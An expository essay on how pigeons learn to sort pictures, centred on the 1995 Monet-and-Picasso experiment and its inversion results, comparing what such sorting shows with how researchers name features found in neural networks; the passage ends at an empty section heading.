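# Pigeons, Monet and Picasso: when does telling categories apart show a concept, and when has a neural network learned a feature?

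## Picture categories, concepts and features: the background

To categorise is to treat different things as members of one class. Comparative psychologists, who compare behaviour and cognition across species, have studied this ability in pigeons since 1964, mostly by showing the birds pictures and giving them food for pecking at one class but not another. Pigeons can pick out photographs of people, trees, cars or chairs. In a 1995 experiment, they learned to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, and then sorted paintings they had never seen. Psychologists have long disputed how much this shows about what goes on in a pigeon's head. Some think the birds have concepts, while others suspect they rely on colour, texture and a good memory. A similar dispute has since arisen over artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, when researchers report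 that a network has learned a "feature" that people would recognise, such as a face or a tree.

### How a pigeon learns to sort pictures

The oldest procedure uses only one response, pecking. A hungry pigeon in a small chamber sees pictures one at a time and either pecks or holds back. Psychologists call a picture S+ if pecking at it produces food and S− if it doesn't (the S stands for stimulus). The bird has to learn the rule from the food alone.

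In a study of the pigeon brain, *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation*, Anderson, Parra and colleagues (2020) trained twelve birds in this way on seven Monets and seven Picassos. Five seconds into each trial, a black dot appeared. The bird had to peck the dot three times and then refrain from pecking for a full second, which kept stray pecks at the dot out of the count for the painting. One of the fourteen paintings then appeared, and the apparatus counted pecks for five seconds. If the painting was an S+, the first peck after those five seconds brought two seconds of access to wheat. If it was an S−, the painting vanished and the feeder lit up for two seconds without any food. Each session showed every painting ten times. The Picassos were S+ for half of the birds and the Monets were S+ for the other half, so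 that a preference for one painter's work could not be mistaken for learning.

A bird's score, the discrimination ratio, is its pecks at S+ pictures divided by its pecks at all pictures. A bird that pecks equally at both painters' pictures scores 0.5, which is chance, and one that pecks only at S+ pictures scores 1. Anderson and colleagues required a ratio of at least 0.85 on two consecutive days before starting the brain recordings. A ratio of 0.85 means between five and six pecks at S+ for every peck at S−.

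This ratio counts pecks, not pictures. Suppose a bird has learned three of the seven S+ paintings, pecks at those and ignores the other eleven. Its ratio is a perfect 1, although it has missed more than half of the class. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, used an index that also reflects such misses. They ranked all the pictures in a session by how fast the bird had pecked at them, and used the ranks to estimate the probability that an S+ picture ranks above an S− picture. Chance is again 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, but the bird in this example would score only about 0.71, if ties count as half.

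Many later experiments use forced choice instead. The bird looks at a picture and then pecks one of several keys, each assigned to a class. The score is the percentage of correct choices.

A bird could score high on any of these measures by memorising the pictures. *Conceptualization in pigeons* (Wasserman, 2016) sets out in steps what it takes to show more than that. A bird that gives one response to a photograph of a car and another to a photograph of a chair has told two photographs apart. If it masters a dozen cars and a dozen chairs, it may still have learned 24 separate answers. So the experimenter runs a transfer test, using cars and chairs that were not in the training set. Even success there would mean little if the bird could not tell the new photographs from the old ones, because it could then answer correctly by repeating a memorised response.

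Transfer on such tests is usually partial. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues) describes a forced-choice experiment in which pigeons learned ten photographs each of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. They then chose the right key out of four for 81% of the old photographs and 64% of the new ones, where guessing would have given 25%. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reports that performance in the field is typically good on new objects but a little lower than on the trained ones. The most likely explanation is that the birds remember some individual pictures and also learn something that carries over to new ones.

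### People, trees, water and one particular woman

This research began at Harvard in 1964, when Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons more than 1,200 colour slides of ordinary scenes and gave them food for pecking when a slide had a person in it. Urcuioli recounts in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* that the people varied widely in number, size, orientation and the colour of their clothes. The pigeons soon pecked quickly at slides with people and little or not at all at the others, and they did the same with slides they had not seen before.

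Herrnstein and Loveland called their report "Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon", a title that, according to Wasserman, met with surprise and scepticism. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) opens with their conclusion that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one. To a behaviourist, though, the word "concept" could be quite modest. In 1950 the psychologists Keller and Schoenfeld had proposed that conceptual behaviour is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes", and that a concept is not something inside the animal. A pigeon that passes a transfer test fully meets that standard. Wasserman accepts their proposal but says that it never caught on outside behaviour analysis.

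The 1976 experiments extended the method to three more classes, with eleven pigeons, each working on only one. The S+ pictures showed trees or parts of trees in one class, water in another (anything from the Atlantic seen from the air to a small puddle), and in the third a particular woman, whom a photographer had followed from time to time for about a year. Each class had 1,600 to 1,840 photographs, half of them S−. Many of the S− pictures were deliberately tricky, including a vine on a cement wall, a stalk of celery, bananas in shiny cellophane, snow and ice without liquid water, the woman's husband wearing her scarf, and a different woman in her apartment.

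Each bird saw 80 slides a day. Pecks at an S+ slide brought food at irregular times, and an S− slide stayed on the screen until ten seconds had passed without a peck. Because a bird could tell from the food that a picture was S+, Herrnstein and colleagues scored only the pecks before the first reward. After about 75 sessions, they ran ten with only new pictures, 800 for each class. On average, a new picture with a tree had about an 85% chance of drawing faster pecking than a new picture without one, and the figure was 79% for water and for the woman. Performance was clearly above chance in 103 of the 108 recorded sessions. The birds did as well with only new pictures as they had in training, when old and new pictures were mixed.

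In 1976, Herrnstein and colleagues gave a reason for calling this a concept that went beyond passing a transfer test. They could find no visible element shared by all the pictures in a class, although the usual theory held that animals learn to respond to such an element. The pigeons pecked at trees whether or not they were green, leafy, upright or branching, but did not peck at the celery, which was green and leafy. It seemed easier to describe the birds' behaviour by what the pictures showed than by any visible element in them. Evolution could not have supplied the classes either. Trees and water have mattered to pigeons for a very long time, but Herrnstein and colleagues called the idea of an inborn category for one young woman living in Cambridge around 1970 "manifest nonsense". They thought it more likely that inborn factors narrow the range of classes a bird will infer from examples.

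The argument from the missing common element is weaker than the data. The researchers searched by eye and found no such element, but some combination of colours, edges and textures could still have distinguished the categories. They acknowledged this, noting that the pictures are only patterns of light, so whatever the pigeons used must have some physical description.

### Sorting, responding to a property, having a concept

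Talk of a pigeon's "tree concept" can therefore cover any of three claims, and they need different evidence:

- The pigeon sorts the pictures correctly, new ones included.
- The pigeon responds to the property that we use to sort them.
- The pigeon has a concept of that property.

The 1976 birds' scores show that they sorted the photographs correctly, but it is harder to say whether they responded to trees. Suppose the photographs with trees happened to contain more fine, irregular texture than the rest. A bird could then peck at texture, know nothing about trees, and still do well on every new picture by the same photographer. Texture would be a low-level cue, a simple property of the input that can be used to separate the classes without any grasp of what defines them. Transfer tests do not expose such a cue if the new pictures contain it too.

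Herrnstein and colleagues also worried about cruder cues that could give the answer away, such as a flicker of light or the sound of a switching circuit. To check, they chose one set of 80 new pictures that they found easy and another that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven birds fell to roughly chance. On the easy set, four birds did better than usual, five did about the same, and two that had just struggled with the hard set failed completely. So it is very likely that nearly all the birds were looking at the pictures, and that what is hard for people tends to be hard for pigeons. The results are some evidence that the birds responded to trees, but not much. A barely visible tree also adds very little texture to a photograph, so a bird that went by texture would have struggled with the hard set too.

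Suppose better tests had ruled out texture and every other stand-in, so that the bird was responding to trees by how they look. A concept is a representation of a class that goes beyond the appearances by which the animal recognises its members, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far beyond them it has to go. Some of the disagreement is about words. Zentall and colleagues note that "concept" has no generally accepted definition, and they count classes whose members look alike as concepts. Pusch and colleagues call such a class a perceptual category and keep "concept" for groups whose members do not all share visible features, so by their usage the pigeons of 1964 learned the category "human" rather than a concept. Two laboratories could therefore agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the pigeons had learned a concept. A sceptical objection would remain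 even if everyone used the same vocabulary. According to *Feature Learning*, a text on how pigeons classify pictures, once a clearly specified model explains the birds' choices by visible properties and the associative strength those properties gained in training, adding a concept is superfluous.

Having a concept does not guarantee using it to sort pictures, either. A person who knows what a tree is might sort the same slides by greenness if that were quicker.

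### The parallel claim about networks

In 1976 Herrnstein and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. Neural networks now identify such things routinely. They are trained much as pigeons are, with feedback on their answers to many examples, and then tested on new ones.

A network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness and colour of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and applies a simple rule to the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives an answer, such as "tree". Training adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly right. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that the units between the first and last layers produce for a particular input.

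A feature is a unit or a direction in this activity that researchers say stands for some property of the input. For example, a single unit's number might be high when the photograph shows a tree and low when it does not. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each unit. Multiplying each unit's number by its weight and adding the products gives a total, which can be high for trees even if no single unit tracks them well.

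Researchers commonly look for features in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, without changing the network. They might run the network on a thousand photographs with trees and a thousand without, record the numbers in one layer, and train the probe to predict from those numbers whether the photograph had trees. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the activity carries information about trees, or about something that tends to appear with them. The researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for.

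A sparse autoencoder, which does not require that decision, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features from a learned set. Each feature is a direction, and there are usually many more features than units in the layer. Training pushes the sum to match the original activity closely while keeping nearly all the features at zero for any one input, which is what "sparse" refers to. Researchers hope that the learned features will correspond to separate properties of the input. They have to name the features themselves, so if the inputs that make a feature most active are nearly all pictures of trees, they call it a tree feature.

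Herrnstein and Loveland would have recognised this way of naming, because with pigeons and networks alike, someone observes what a response goes with and names it after the property that stands out to a human eye. Network researchers have a large advantage in that they can inspect every number inside the network, while pigeon trainers mostly have pecks to go on. But the numbers still have to be interpreted, and a "tree feature" may follow leafy texture, just as a pigeon may. It is easy to infer a concept from correct sorting without noticing the inference. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a paper on networks, cites pigeons' ability to classify new pictures as "person" or "nonperson" as an indication that they can learn perceptual concepts. That may be right, but correct sorting alone does not establish it, for birds or for networks. What further evidence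 would show that a pigeon or a network responds to the very property that people sort by, and what more would it take to credit the pigeon with a concept of that property, or the network with a feature for it?

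## The Monet and Picasso experiment of 1995

Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, tested what pigeons at Keio University in Japan used to tell the two painters' work apart. They altered paintings that the birds already sorted correctly. If a bird still sorted a painting correctly without its colour, it didn't need the colour. They also tested the birds on new paintings. The work won that year's Ig Nobel Prize in psychology (Hamada and Power News, *Monet or Picasso?*).

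Pigeons had already learned to tell Bach from Stravinsky. According to Happy Turtle Things' *Pigeon art critics*, the team wanted to know whether the birds could do something similar with visual art, and whether recognisable things in a painting matter to them. Monet, an impressionist, painted scenes with real objects that are easy to pick out. Picasso's cubist pictures break objects into angular pieces, so viewers often have trouble finding them.

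A painter's works also form an unusual kind of class, because their subjects don't determine what belongs. A Monet of a bridge and a Monet of a haystack belong together because of who painted them and how. *Learning an Artist's Style*, in which Vokey and Tangen later simulated the experiment on a computer, contrasts it with the tree and water experiments of 1976, where the object in the photograph defined the class and the photograph's overall look was irrelevant.

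### Eight birds, ten paintings by each artist

The experimenters used eight pigeons that had never been in an experiment. According to Gizmodo's *An Experiment To Make Pigeons Into Art Critics Doesn't Go Far Enough*, they kept the birds at 80% of their free-feeding weight so that they would work for food. The birds first learned to peck at a lit key with no picture present. The experimenters then split them into two groups, with four birds in each according to Beaks and Bones' *Pigeons can recognize a Picasso*. For one group, the Monets were S+ and the Picassos S−, and for the other, the reverse. The reward was hemp seed.

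Each bird trained on twenty paintings, ten by each artist. According to Vokey and Tangen, half of the birds saw one set of paintings (Set A) as colour slides, and the other half saw a second set (Set B) on video. Using two sets gives some protection against a result that depends on one lucky choice of pictures. But the set and the display changed together, so if the two groups had behaved differently, it would have been impossible to tell whether the paintings or the display was responsible.

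The Picassos in Set A all came from his cubist period, because the experimenters wanted paintings typical of each artist. So the birds learned to tell impressionist Monets from cubist Picassos, which is narrower than telling one painter from the other. Gizmodo rightly complains that nobody tested the birds on an atypical Picasso, such as a Blue Period painting, which is not cubist.

Paintings come in different shapes, which the pigeons could have used as a cue. To make the slides, the team enlarged or reduced each picture until its shorter side filled the frame, then trimmed the longer side equally at both ends, so every slide had the same outline.

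Each bird trained until it reached a response ratio of 90% twice in succession, and all eight did. If the ratio works like the discrimination ratio described earlier, 90% means nine pecks at S+ paintings for every peck at S−. Vokey and Tangen give the range as 6 to 22 trials, each covering all twenty paintings, while Beaks and Bones gives 6 to 24 sessions, and Hamada and Power News report that the birds sorted accurately by the twentieth day. Vokey and Tangen's simulation treats a trial as a single showing of each painting. If that is right, the quickest bird had seen each picture only about six times.

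A bird could reach that criterion from memory alone, so everything of interest lies in the tests that followed.

### Grey and blurred paintings

The experimenters stopped giving food during the tests because it would have taught the birds the right answer to each altered picture.

Colour was an obvious low-level cue, so the first test showed the training paintings without it. Sharpness was another, because Picasso's paintings tend to have crisper edges than Monet's, so the second test showed the paintings blurred. Vokey and Tangen report that the birds could still tell the two painters' work apart in both tests. *Pigeon Discrimination Article review* (2020), an anonymous summary of the experiment, adds that one change or the other affected some birds, but with no pattern to suggest that the birds relied on colour or sharpness in particular.

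A bird that passed both tests was probably not using colour alone or sharp edges alone, but it could have been using both. It could have relied on edges when the pictures had no colour and on colour when they were blurred. Removing both cues at once would have been a harder test. Blurring also preserves large-scale patterns, such as the rough arrangement of light and dark.

### What happened to the upside-down Monets

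In the third test, the birds saw some of the training paintings reversed left to right and some upside down. This inversion test produced the experiment's best-known result, but accounts of that result contradict each other.

In their abstract, reprinted in WTF Fun Fact's *Pigeons Can Tell the Difference Between Monet and Picasso*, Watanabe and colleagues report that upside-down Monets "disrupted the discrimination" and that inverted Picassos did not. Gizmodo says the birds couldn't recognize an upside-down Monet. Happy Turtle Things reports that the birds still chose correctly in the great majority of cases across the tests, but that their accuracy clearly dropped for Monets. Vokey and Tangen write that the discrimination survived both kinds of reversal at a lower level, and that the loss was greater for the upside-down pictures. Hamada and Power News, who spoke to Watanabe, describe accuracy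 as "comparable" regardless of how the team displayed the paintings.

The last of these is the easiest to discount. It lists paintings shown in segments, which were not among the 1995 tests but resemble tests Watanabe later ran with other painters, so it probably conflates several experiments. Gizmodo seems to have read "disrupted" as "destroyed", though the word can mean something weaker. Of the secondhand accounts, Vokey and Tangen's deserves the most weight, because they worked from the same paintings and had corresponded with Watanabe about how the slides were made. But their verdict covers all eight birds together. If the Picasso group's performance held steady and the Monet group's collapsed, the average would still look like a discrimination that had weakened but survived.

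The abstract gives the result by painter, but every bird had seen both painters' work, so this doesn't show which birds were affected. *Pigeon Discrimination Article review* reports that responding fell in the birds for which Monets were S+ but not in those for which Picassos were. This anonymous summary is weak authority, but the two accounts are consistent if the effect appeared in each group's responses to the pictures it had learned to peck.

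An example with invented numbers shows why the group matters. Suppose a Monet S+ bird makes 90 pecks at Monets for every 10 at Picassos, and that turning the Monets upside down halves its pecking at them and changes nothing else. Its ratio falls from 0.90 to about 0.82. Now suppose a Picasso S+ bird makes 90 pecks at Picassos for every 10 at Monets. If inversion also halves this bird's pecking at Monets, the 10 become 5 and its ratio rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. The same proportional drop in pecking would count as a failure in the first group and a slight improvement in the second. The example also suggests how writers could disagree about whether the discrimination was disrupted or intact, since a bird that pecks half as often at the inverted pictures still scores far above 0.5.

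Inversion most likely caused a partial loss of discrimination, and only in the birds for which Monets were S+. Those birds probably stayed above chance, but this is less certain than the drop in their performance.

"Upside down" can mean a half turn, like a painting hung the wrong way up, or a flip from top to bottom, like a reflection in a lake. Only the half turn also swaps left and right. Watanabe and colleagues use both "upside-down" and "inverted" in their abstract, and either word fits either operation. Vokey and Tangen label the two manipulations in their simulation "UpDown" and "LeftRight", which sounds more like a pair of flips, but that is weak evidence about what the pigeons saw. The ambiguity probably matters little, because the two operations differ only by a left-right reversal, which disrupted the pigeons' performance less than inversion did.

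### The experimenters' own reading

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the objects depicted in the impressionist paintings, but not those in the cubist ones, controlled the birds' behaviour. Real objects have a usual way up, so if a pigeon pecks at a Monet because of the things in it, turning the picture upside down should make those things harder to recognise. A cubist painting has few recognisable objects, so a bird that has learned to peck at it must be using something else, which inversion may not affect. This reading therefore predicts the difference between the painters. Watanabe and colleagues write only that the result "may indicate" this, though later accounts often omit the hedge. Other researchers have taken the drop in performance on inverted Monets as a sign that the birds used low-level cues.

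If depicted objects controlled the pecking at Monets, as the explanation of the inversion result proposes, then the birds had learned to recognise Monets at least partly by their subject matter. Subject matter is not supposed to count when the class is a painter's style. A reader who accepts this explanation should therefore be more cautious about the headline claim that pigeons can recognise an artist's style.

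### New paintings and other painters

The fourth test measured transfer to new paintings. Scienceline's *Impressionist or cubist?* (2012) notes that the experimenters included a few familiar paintings for comparison. Beaks and Bones reports that the birds responded to new Monets and Picassos as they had been trained to, but less accurately than to the paintings used in training. Experiments with pigeons and photographs usually give the same result.

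The test also included paintings by other artists. Birds trained to peck at Monets tended to peck at Cézannes and Renoirs, and those trained to peck at Picassos tended to peck at Braques and Matisses. Watanabe and colleagues cautiously conclude that complex pictures can control pigeons' behaviour "in ways that suggest categorization".

Delacroix painted before the impressionists and belonged to neither school, but his pictures are full of recognisable people and animals. If a Monet S+ bird simply pecked at paintings with recognisable objects in them, it should have responded to Delacroix about as much as to Renoir. Vokey and Tangen's simulated pigeons placed him somewhere between the two schools, and they count this as a match with the real birds. An intermediate response is weak evidence against the simplest version of the object explanation, but not against a version in which the birds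 had learned particular kinds of object, such as the plants and water common in Monet.

All of this transfer took place between two classes, which makes it easier than it looks. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* reports an experiment in which monkeys and people had to sort paintings into four classes at once. It points out that, in general, shortcuts can solve a task with two classes but would fail with more. A pigeon that pecks at Monets may have learned only not to peck at anything angular. It would then peck at Renoirs and not at Braques without having learned anything about impressionism.

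### Two more birds and a mixed class

In a second experiment, the team trained two pigeons on a pseudo-category. The S+ pictures included paintings by both artists, so neither painter's style could separate them from the S− pictures. The team then repeated the tests for colour, blur and reversal. Repeating the test with new paintings would have been pointless, because a new Monet has no correct place in an arbitrary category.

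Both birds reached the criterion, so pigeons can evidently learn a set of this size picture by picture. The eight birds in the first experiment could have learned their training pictures the same way. *Pigeon Discrimination Article review* also describes the Picasso S+ birds of the first experiment as telling individual paintings apart within a class. If so, they remembered some individual pictures, as pigeons trained on photographs probably do.

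When the paintings in the mixed class were reversed or turned over, one of the two birds responded less and the other did not. Popular accounts tend to skip this experiment or misdescribe it. In *Picasso, Monet And Pigeons*, Rozdzenski (2018) writes that the new birds picked out the correct painter, but recognizing the painter was no help because the class mixed the two painters' work.

### How much eight birds can support

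Whether eight birds are enough depends on the claim. They are plenty to show that pigeons *can* learn to tell these Monets from these Picassos. Each bird is almost an experiment of its own, with many responses to many pictures, and would be very unlikely to reach 90% twice in a row by guessing. All eight did so, on two different sets of paintings. The transfer result is nearly as secure, because it appeared in both groups and extended to several other artists.

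The claim about inversion is much weaker because it compares one group with the other. Eight birds can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if every bird in the Monet group had shown a larger fall in performance than every bird in the Picasso group, that result would occur by chance once in 70 experiments. Any overlap between the groups would make chance a more plausible explanation. If the experimenters divided slides and video evenly within each group, as one would expect, each combination of painter and display had only two birds.

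The small number of paintings also limits the conclusions. Four birds that each learned ten pictures by one impressionist provide little evidence about impressionism in general. If several of the Monets in a set happened to have a bright sky at the top, for instance, inversion would have moved the sky to the bottom in all of them, and testing more pigeons on the same slides would not have removed the problem. In the mixed class, one bird's performance dropped and the other's didn't, which supports no conclusion about inversion.

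### Later studies with paintings

The basic result has held up. Watanabe (2001), in *Van Gogh, Chagall and pigeons*, trained pigeons to tell Van Gogh from Chagall, and the birds could again tell apart new paintings by the same artists. They could still do so when the paintings were shown in black and white or partly covered, so they did not depend on colour or on any single part of a picture. They had difficulty with mosaic versions, which replace fine detail with blocks, and they made more errors the more heavily Watanabe had processed a picture.

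People who took the same tests also generalised to the new paintings, and their accuracy fell as the mosaic got coarser. Watanabe concludes that the visual cognition of pigeons is comparable to that of humans. The scores support a more modest conclusion, because coarse blocks remove information for any viewer. Accuracy could therefore fall in both species even if they told Van Gogh from Chagall in quite different ways.

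Yamaguchi, Kitamura and Ito (2003), in *The effect of visual displays for stimulus presentation on pigeons' discrimination*, tested whether the type of screen affects how well pigeons tell Monet from Picasso, using a larger set of 40 paintings. Each painting stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, followed by five seconds of darkness, and pecks at an S+ painting brought food at unpredictable times, on average every 15 seconds. Once the birds had learned the set, the team stopped the food and showed them new paintings by Monet, Picasso, Cézanne, Renoir, Matisse and Delacroix. The birds categorised better on a liquid crystal display than on a cathode ray tube, the older kind of television screen. A video monitor in 1995 was almost certainly a cathode ray tube, so half of the original birds may have seen a poorer picture. A difference of a few percentage points between painting studies may therefore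 come from the equipment.

For their recordings from pigeon brains, Anderson and colleagues repeated the discrimination with fourteen paintings from the 1995 list, shown in black and white from the start. All twelve birds easily told the two painters apart, with no reliable difference between those rewarded for Monets and those rewarded for Picassos. Upright Monets are therefore probably not harder for pigeons to learn, which would have been one explanation for why inversion disrupted the discrimination of Monets in 1995. Neither the 2001 abstract nor the 2003 one reports an inversion test, and the 2020 experiment kept its paintings upright. The difference between Monet and Picasso under inversion has therefore not been replicated as often as the basic discrimination.

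Honeybees and mice can also learn to tell two artists' paintings apart. Scienceline describes an experiment by Wen Wu's team in which honeybees learned to fly towards one artist's prints for sugar water. With new Monets and Picassos they did worse than in training but still better than chance, and slightly better in greyscale than in colour. Mice have much poorer eyesight than pigeons, but Watanabe (2013), in *Preference for and Discrimination of Paintings by Mice*, taught four of them to choose between a Kandinsky and a Mondrian on a touch screen. They needed 16 to 43 sessions to learn the first pair of paintings but only two to four for the fourth pair. Their performance dropped almost to chance when they were shown a Picasso and a Renoir instead.

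Watanabe's interpretation of the mouse results is more cautious than the 1995 interpretation of the pigeon results. He wrote that objects are easy to find in Renoir, mostly hard to find in Picasso and impossible to detect in Kandinsky or Mondrian, and that the crucial cues remain unknown. He thought the mice were probably discriminating "meaningless visual patterns".

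## What turning a picture upside down can show

Turning a painting upside down doesn't change its colours, its brushwork or the sharpness of its edges. If a pigeon then sorts the painting less accurately, either it was relying on something that depends on the picture's orientation, or the change itself put it off. In the 1995 experiment, the birds' accuracy dropped for inverted Monets but apparently not for inverted Picassos. At least three explanations fit this difference, and only one involves the birds recognising anything in the paintings.

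### Objects, layout or mere oddness

The experimenters' explanation was that inversion made the objects in the Monets hard to recognise, whereas the Picassos had few recognisable objects to begin with. A pigeon that "recognises an object" might take a painted tree for a tree, or it might have learned a shape that recurs in the Monets, without connecting it to anything outside the chamber, and lose track of that shape when it is upside down. Bovet and Vauclair (2000) point out that success in sorting photographs doesn't prove that animals understand what the photographs represent, and that some studies have shown they don't. Weisman and Spetch (2010), in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects*, call it a serious error to assume such understanding without independent evidence. Engineers design photographs and screens for human eyes, which have three kinds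 of colour-sensitive cone, while birds have at least four.

Weisman and Spetch review a 1994 experiment in which Ryan and Lea tried to teach six pigeons to tell ten slides of one pigeon from ten slides of another. Only one bird learned to do it, although pigeons readily told live pigeons apart. If a photograph is such a poor substitute for a real pigeon, it would be surprising if pigeons recognised a boat in an impressionist painting as a boat. The more modest explanation, that the birds trained on paintings had learned recurring shapes, is easier to believe.

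The layout explanation doesn't depend on objects of either kind. Landscapes tend to have a bright sky above darker ground, and a bird could learn to peck at pictures that are brighter at the top. Inversion would put the bright part at the bottom. Vokey and Tangen's simulated pigeons, which used only pixel values, were also less accurate on upside-down paintings.

The third possibility is that the birds pecked less at pictures that looked odd. Psychologists call this generalisation decrement, the drop in responding that follows any change from the training stimulus, whatever the animal has learned. Inverting the Monets would then lower the score of a bird with Monet as S+, but not that of a bird with Picasso as S+, which hardly pecked at Monets anyway.

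That accounts for the difference between the two groups of birds, but it doesn't explain why the Picasso S+ birds kept pecking at inverted Picassos, which should have looked odd too. An inverted cubist painting would have to look less strange to a pigeon than an inverted landscape does. It may well, if the cubist painting has no obvious top or bottom, but then the oddness explanation relies on the main assumption of the layout explanation. Grey and blurred paintings must also have looked unfamiliar, and the birds could still tell those apart.

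Evidence is mixed on whether pigeons peck less at altered pictures. In *Interpreting the effects of image manipulation on picture perception in pigeons*, Goto, Lea and colleagues (2011) trained twelve pigeons to peck at cat faces but not dog faces, or the reverse, and then tested them with degraded versions. The birds pecked almost as much as before at the pictures they had been trained to peck (S+), but more at those they had been trained not to peck (S−). The researchers describe this as the common result with the peck-or-hold-back procedure. If the 1995 birds had behaved the same way, those with Picasso as S+ would have had trouble with inverted Monets. The anonymous summary of that experiment reports the opposite.

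Different feeding rules may explain the discrepancy. Goto and colleagues kept rewarding pecks at altered S+ pictures to avoid discouraging the birds, whereas the 1995 team stopped all food during the tests. Troje, Huber and colleagues (1998), in *Categorical learning in pigeons*, found that pigeons pecked less overall at altered pictures when those pictures earned no food. So the pigeons in 1995 probably pecked less at the inverted Monets in part because the pictures looked odd, though this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

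### An invented bird that sees only brightness

Suppose a pigeon responds only to the average brightness of the top half of a picture minus that of the bottom half. The figures in this example are invented. Each Monet scores +40, because its sky is brighter than its ground, and each Picasso scores 0. Training teaches the bird to treat anything above +20, the halfway point, as a Monet and anything below it as a Picasso, so it sorts every training picture correctly.

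| Picture | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | +40, treated as a Monet | −40, treated as a Picasso |
| Picasso | 0, treated as a Picasso | 0, treated as a Picasso |

Turning a picture upside down reverses the sign of its score. This moves every Monet across the boundary, while the Picassos, which score zero, stay where they were. The bird therefore misclassifies inverted Monets but still gets inverted Picassos right, even though it doesn't rely on boats or trees and knows nothing about either painter's style.

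A cue based on the average brightness of the top and bottom halves would also pass the other 1995 tests on the training pictures. Removing the colour from a painting mostly preserves its pattern of light and dark, blurring barely changes the average brightness of each half, and reversing the picture left to right keeps the top at the top. A very crude cue can therefore reproduce the broad pattern of the pigeons' results on all these tests.

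Real pigeons were probably not as simple as the invented bird, which gets every inverted Monet wrong. The 1995 birds most likely lost only some of their accuracy. Some real Monets will also have a dark sky or pale snow in the foreground, and a bird would have to learn those some other way. A more realistic pigeon might combine the brightness difference with colour, edges and a few memorised pictures. Inversion would then make the brightness difference misleading but leave the other cues intact.

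The birds that had Picasso as S+ also pose a problem. If they used the same boundary, they should have pecked at an inverted Monet at −40, but the anonymous summary reports no such change. The object explanation has a similar problem if these birds had learned to peck at pictures without recognisable things in them, since an inverted Monet would seem to be such a picture. Either explanation could still hold if the Picasso S+ birds had learned something about Picassos, perhaps their angular shapes, and paid little attention to what Monets were like.

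### Why the result hardly favours either side

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move someone between two explanations. It is the probability of getting that result if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the other is true. Multiplying the odds one gave beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if objects) ÷ P(result if brightness)

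Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a loss confined to Monet had an 80% chance of appearing if the birds used objects and a 70% chance if they used the brightness difference. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, so someone who began with even odds should now give objects a probability of about 53%. Someone who put the two chances the other way round would end up at 47%. The result therefore does little to distinguish objects from brightness, so it is weak evidence for low-level cues too. It does count against explanations under which it was unlikely, such as the birds using colour alone.

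In a better test, the explanations would predict different results. An experimenter could darken the top half of each Monet and lighten the bottom half until their average brightness matched. The invented bird's score for a balanced Monet is 0, so the bird would fail even with the picture upright, and inverting it would make no further difference. A bird that recognised objects should succeed with the balanced Monet upright and have trouble only when it was inverted. The table gives the predictions for this and some other tests, taking each explanation on its own.

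| Test | Objects | Top-to-bottom brightness | Oddness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Monets, with one key for each painter | Choices near chance | Choices reversed, towards the Picasso key | Little change, because the bird must peck one key or the other |
| Brightness-balanced Monets, upright | Little loss | Clear loss | Some loss of pecking |
| Brightness-balanced Monets, inverted | Clear loss | No further loss | Further loss of pecking |
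| Cubist paintings with clear objects and even brightness, inverted | Clear loss | No loss | Some loss of pecking |

Suppose the pigeons sorted the balanced Monets well when the pictures were upright and badly when they were upside down. If that result had an 80% chance under the object explanation and a 10% chance under the brightness explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and the reader who gave the object explanation a 53% chance should now give it about 90%.

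The prediction about reversed choices is less secure. If a bird has learned to peck the Picasso key for pictures without recognisable objects, and inversion makes Monet's objects unrecognisable, then the object explanation also predicts a reversal. The choice of paintings matters too. A close view of water lilies, with no horizon and no obvious top, would be a poor choice because all three explanations could predict that inversion would barely reduce accuracy.

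Troje and colleagues ran a test much like the brightness test, using human faces. They trained 24 pigeons to tell men from women in pictures made from laser scans. One group of eight saw the original faces. Another saw faces that all had the same average shape and differed only in what the researchers call texture, the pattern of colour and brightness over the surface. The last group saw faces that all had the same average texture and differed only in shape. By the end of training, the original-face group averaged 0.86 on the ranking score from the 1976 tree experiments, the texture group 0.78 and the shape group 0.62, where chance is 0.5. Pigeons that had learned with the original faces did much better on texture alone (0.75) than on shape alone (0.59).

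The men's faces were darker on average than the women's, and nearly all the birds whose pictures included texture pecked in a way that tracked the brightness of individual faces. Troje and colleagues therefore showed the texture-only group pictures in which the average brightness of the men's and women's faces had been swapped. A bird that used only brightness would have reversed its choices and scored well below 0.5. The group averaged 0.55, with individual birds between 0.42 and 0.69. The highest score came from the one bird in the group whose pecking had not tracked brightness in training.

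Performance fell to roughly chance but did not reverse, as one would expect if brightness had been one cue among several. The team then trained the same birds on faces of equal brightness, and the birds averaged 0.77, about as well as before. This showed that pigeons can do without brightness, even though the swap had shown that they were using it. To find out whether the birds in the 1995 study used brightness, one would want the swap, because a bird trained from the start on brightness-balanced Monets might simply learn a different cue.

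### People fail upside down on what they know best

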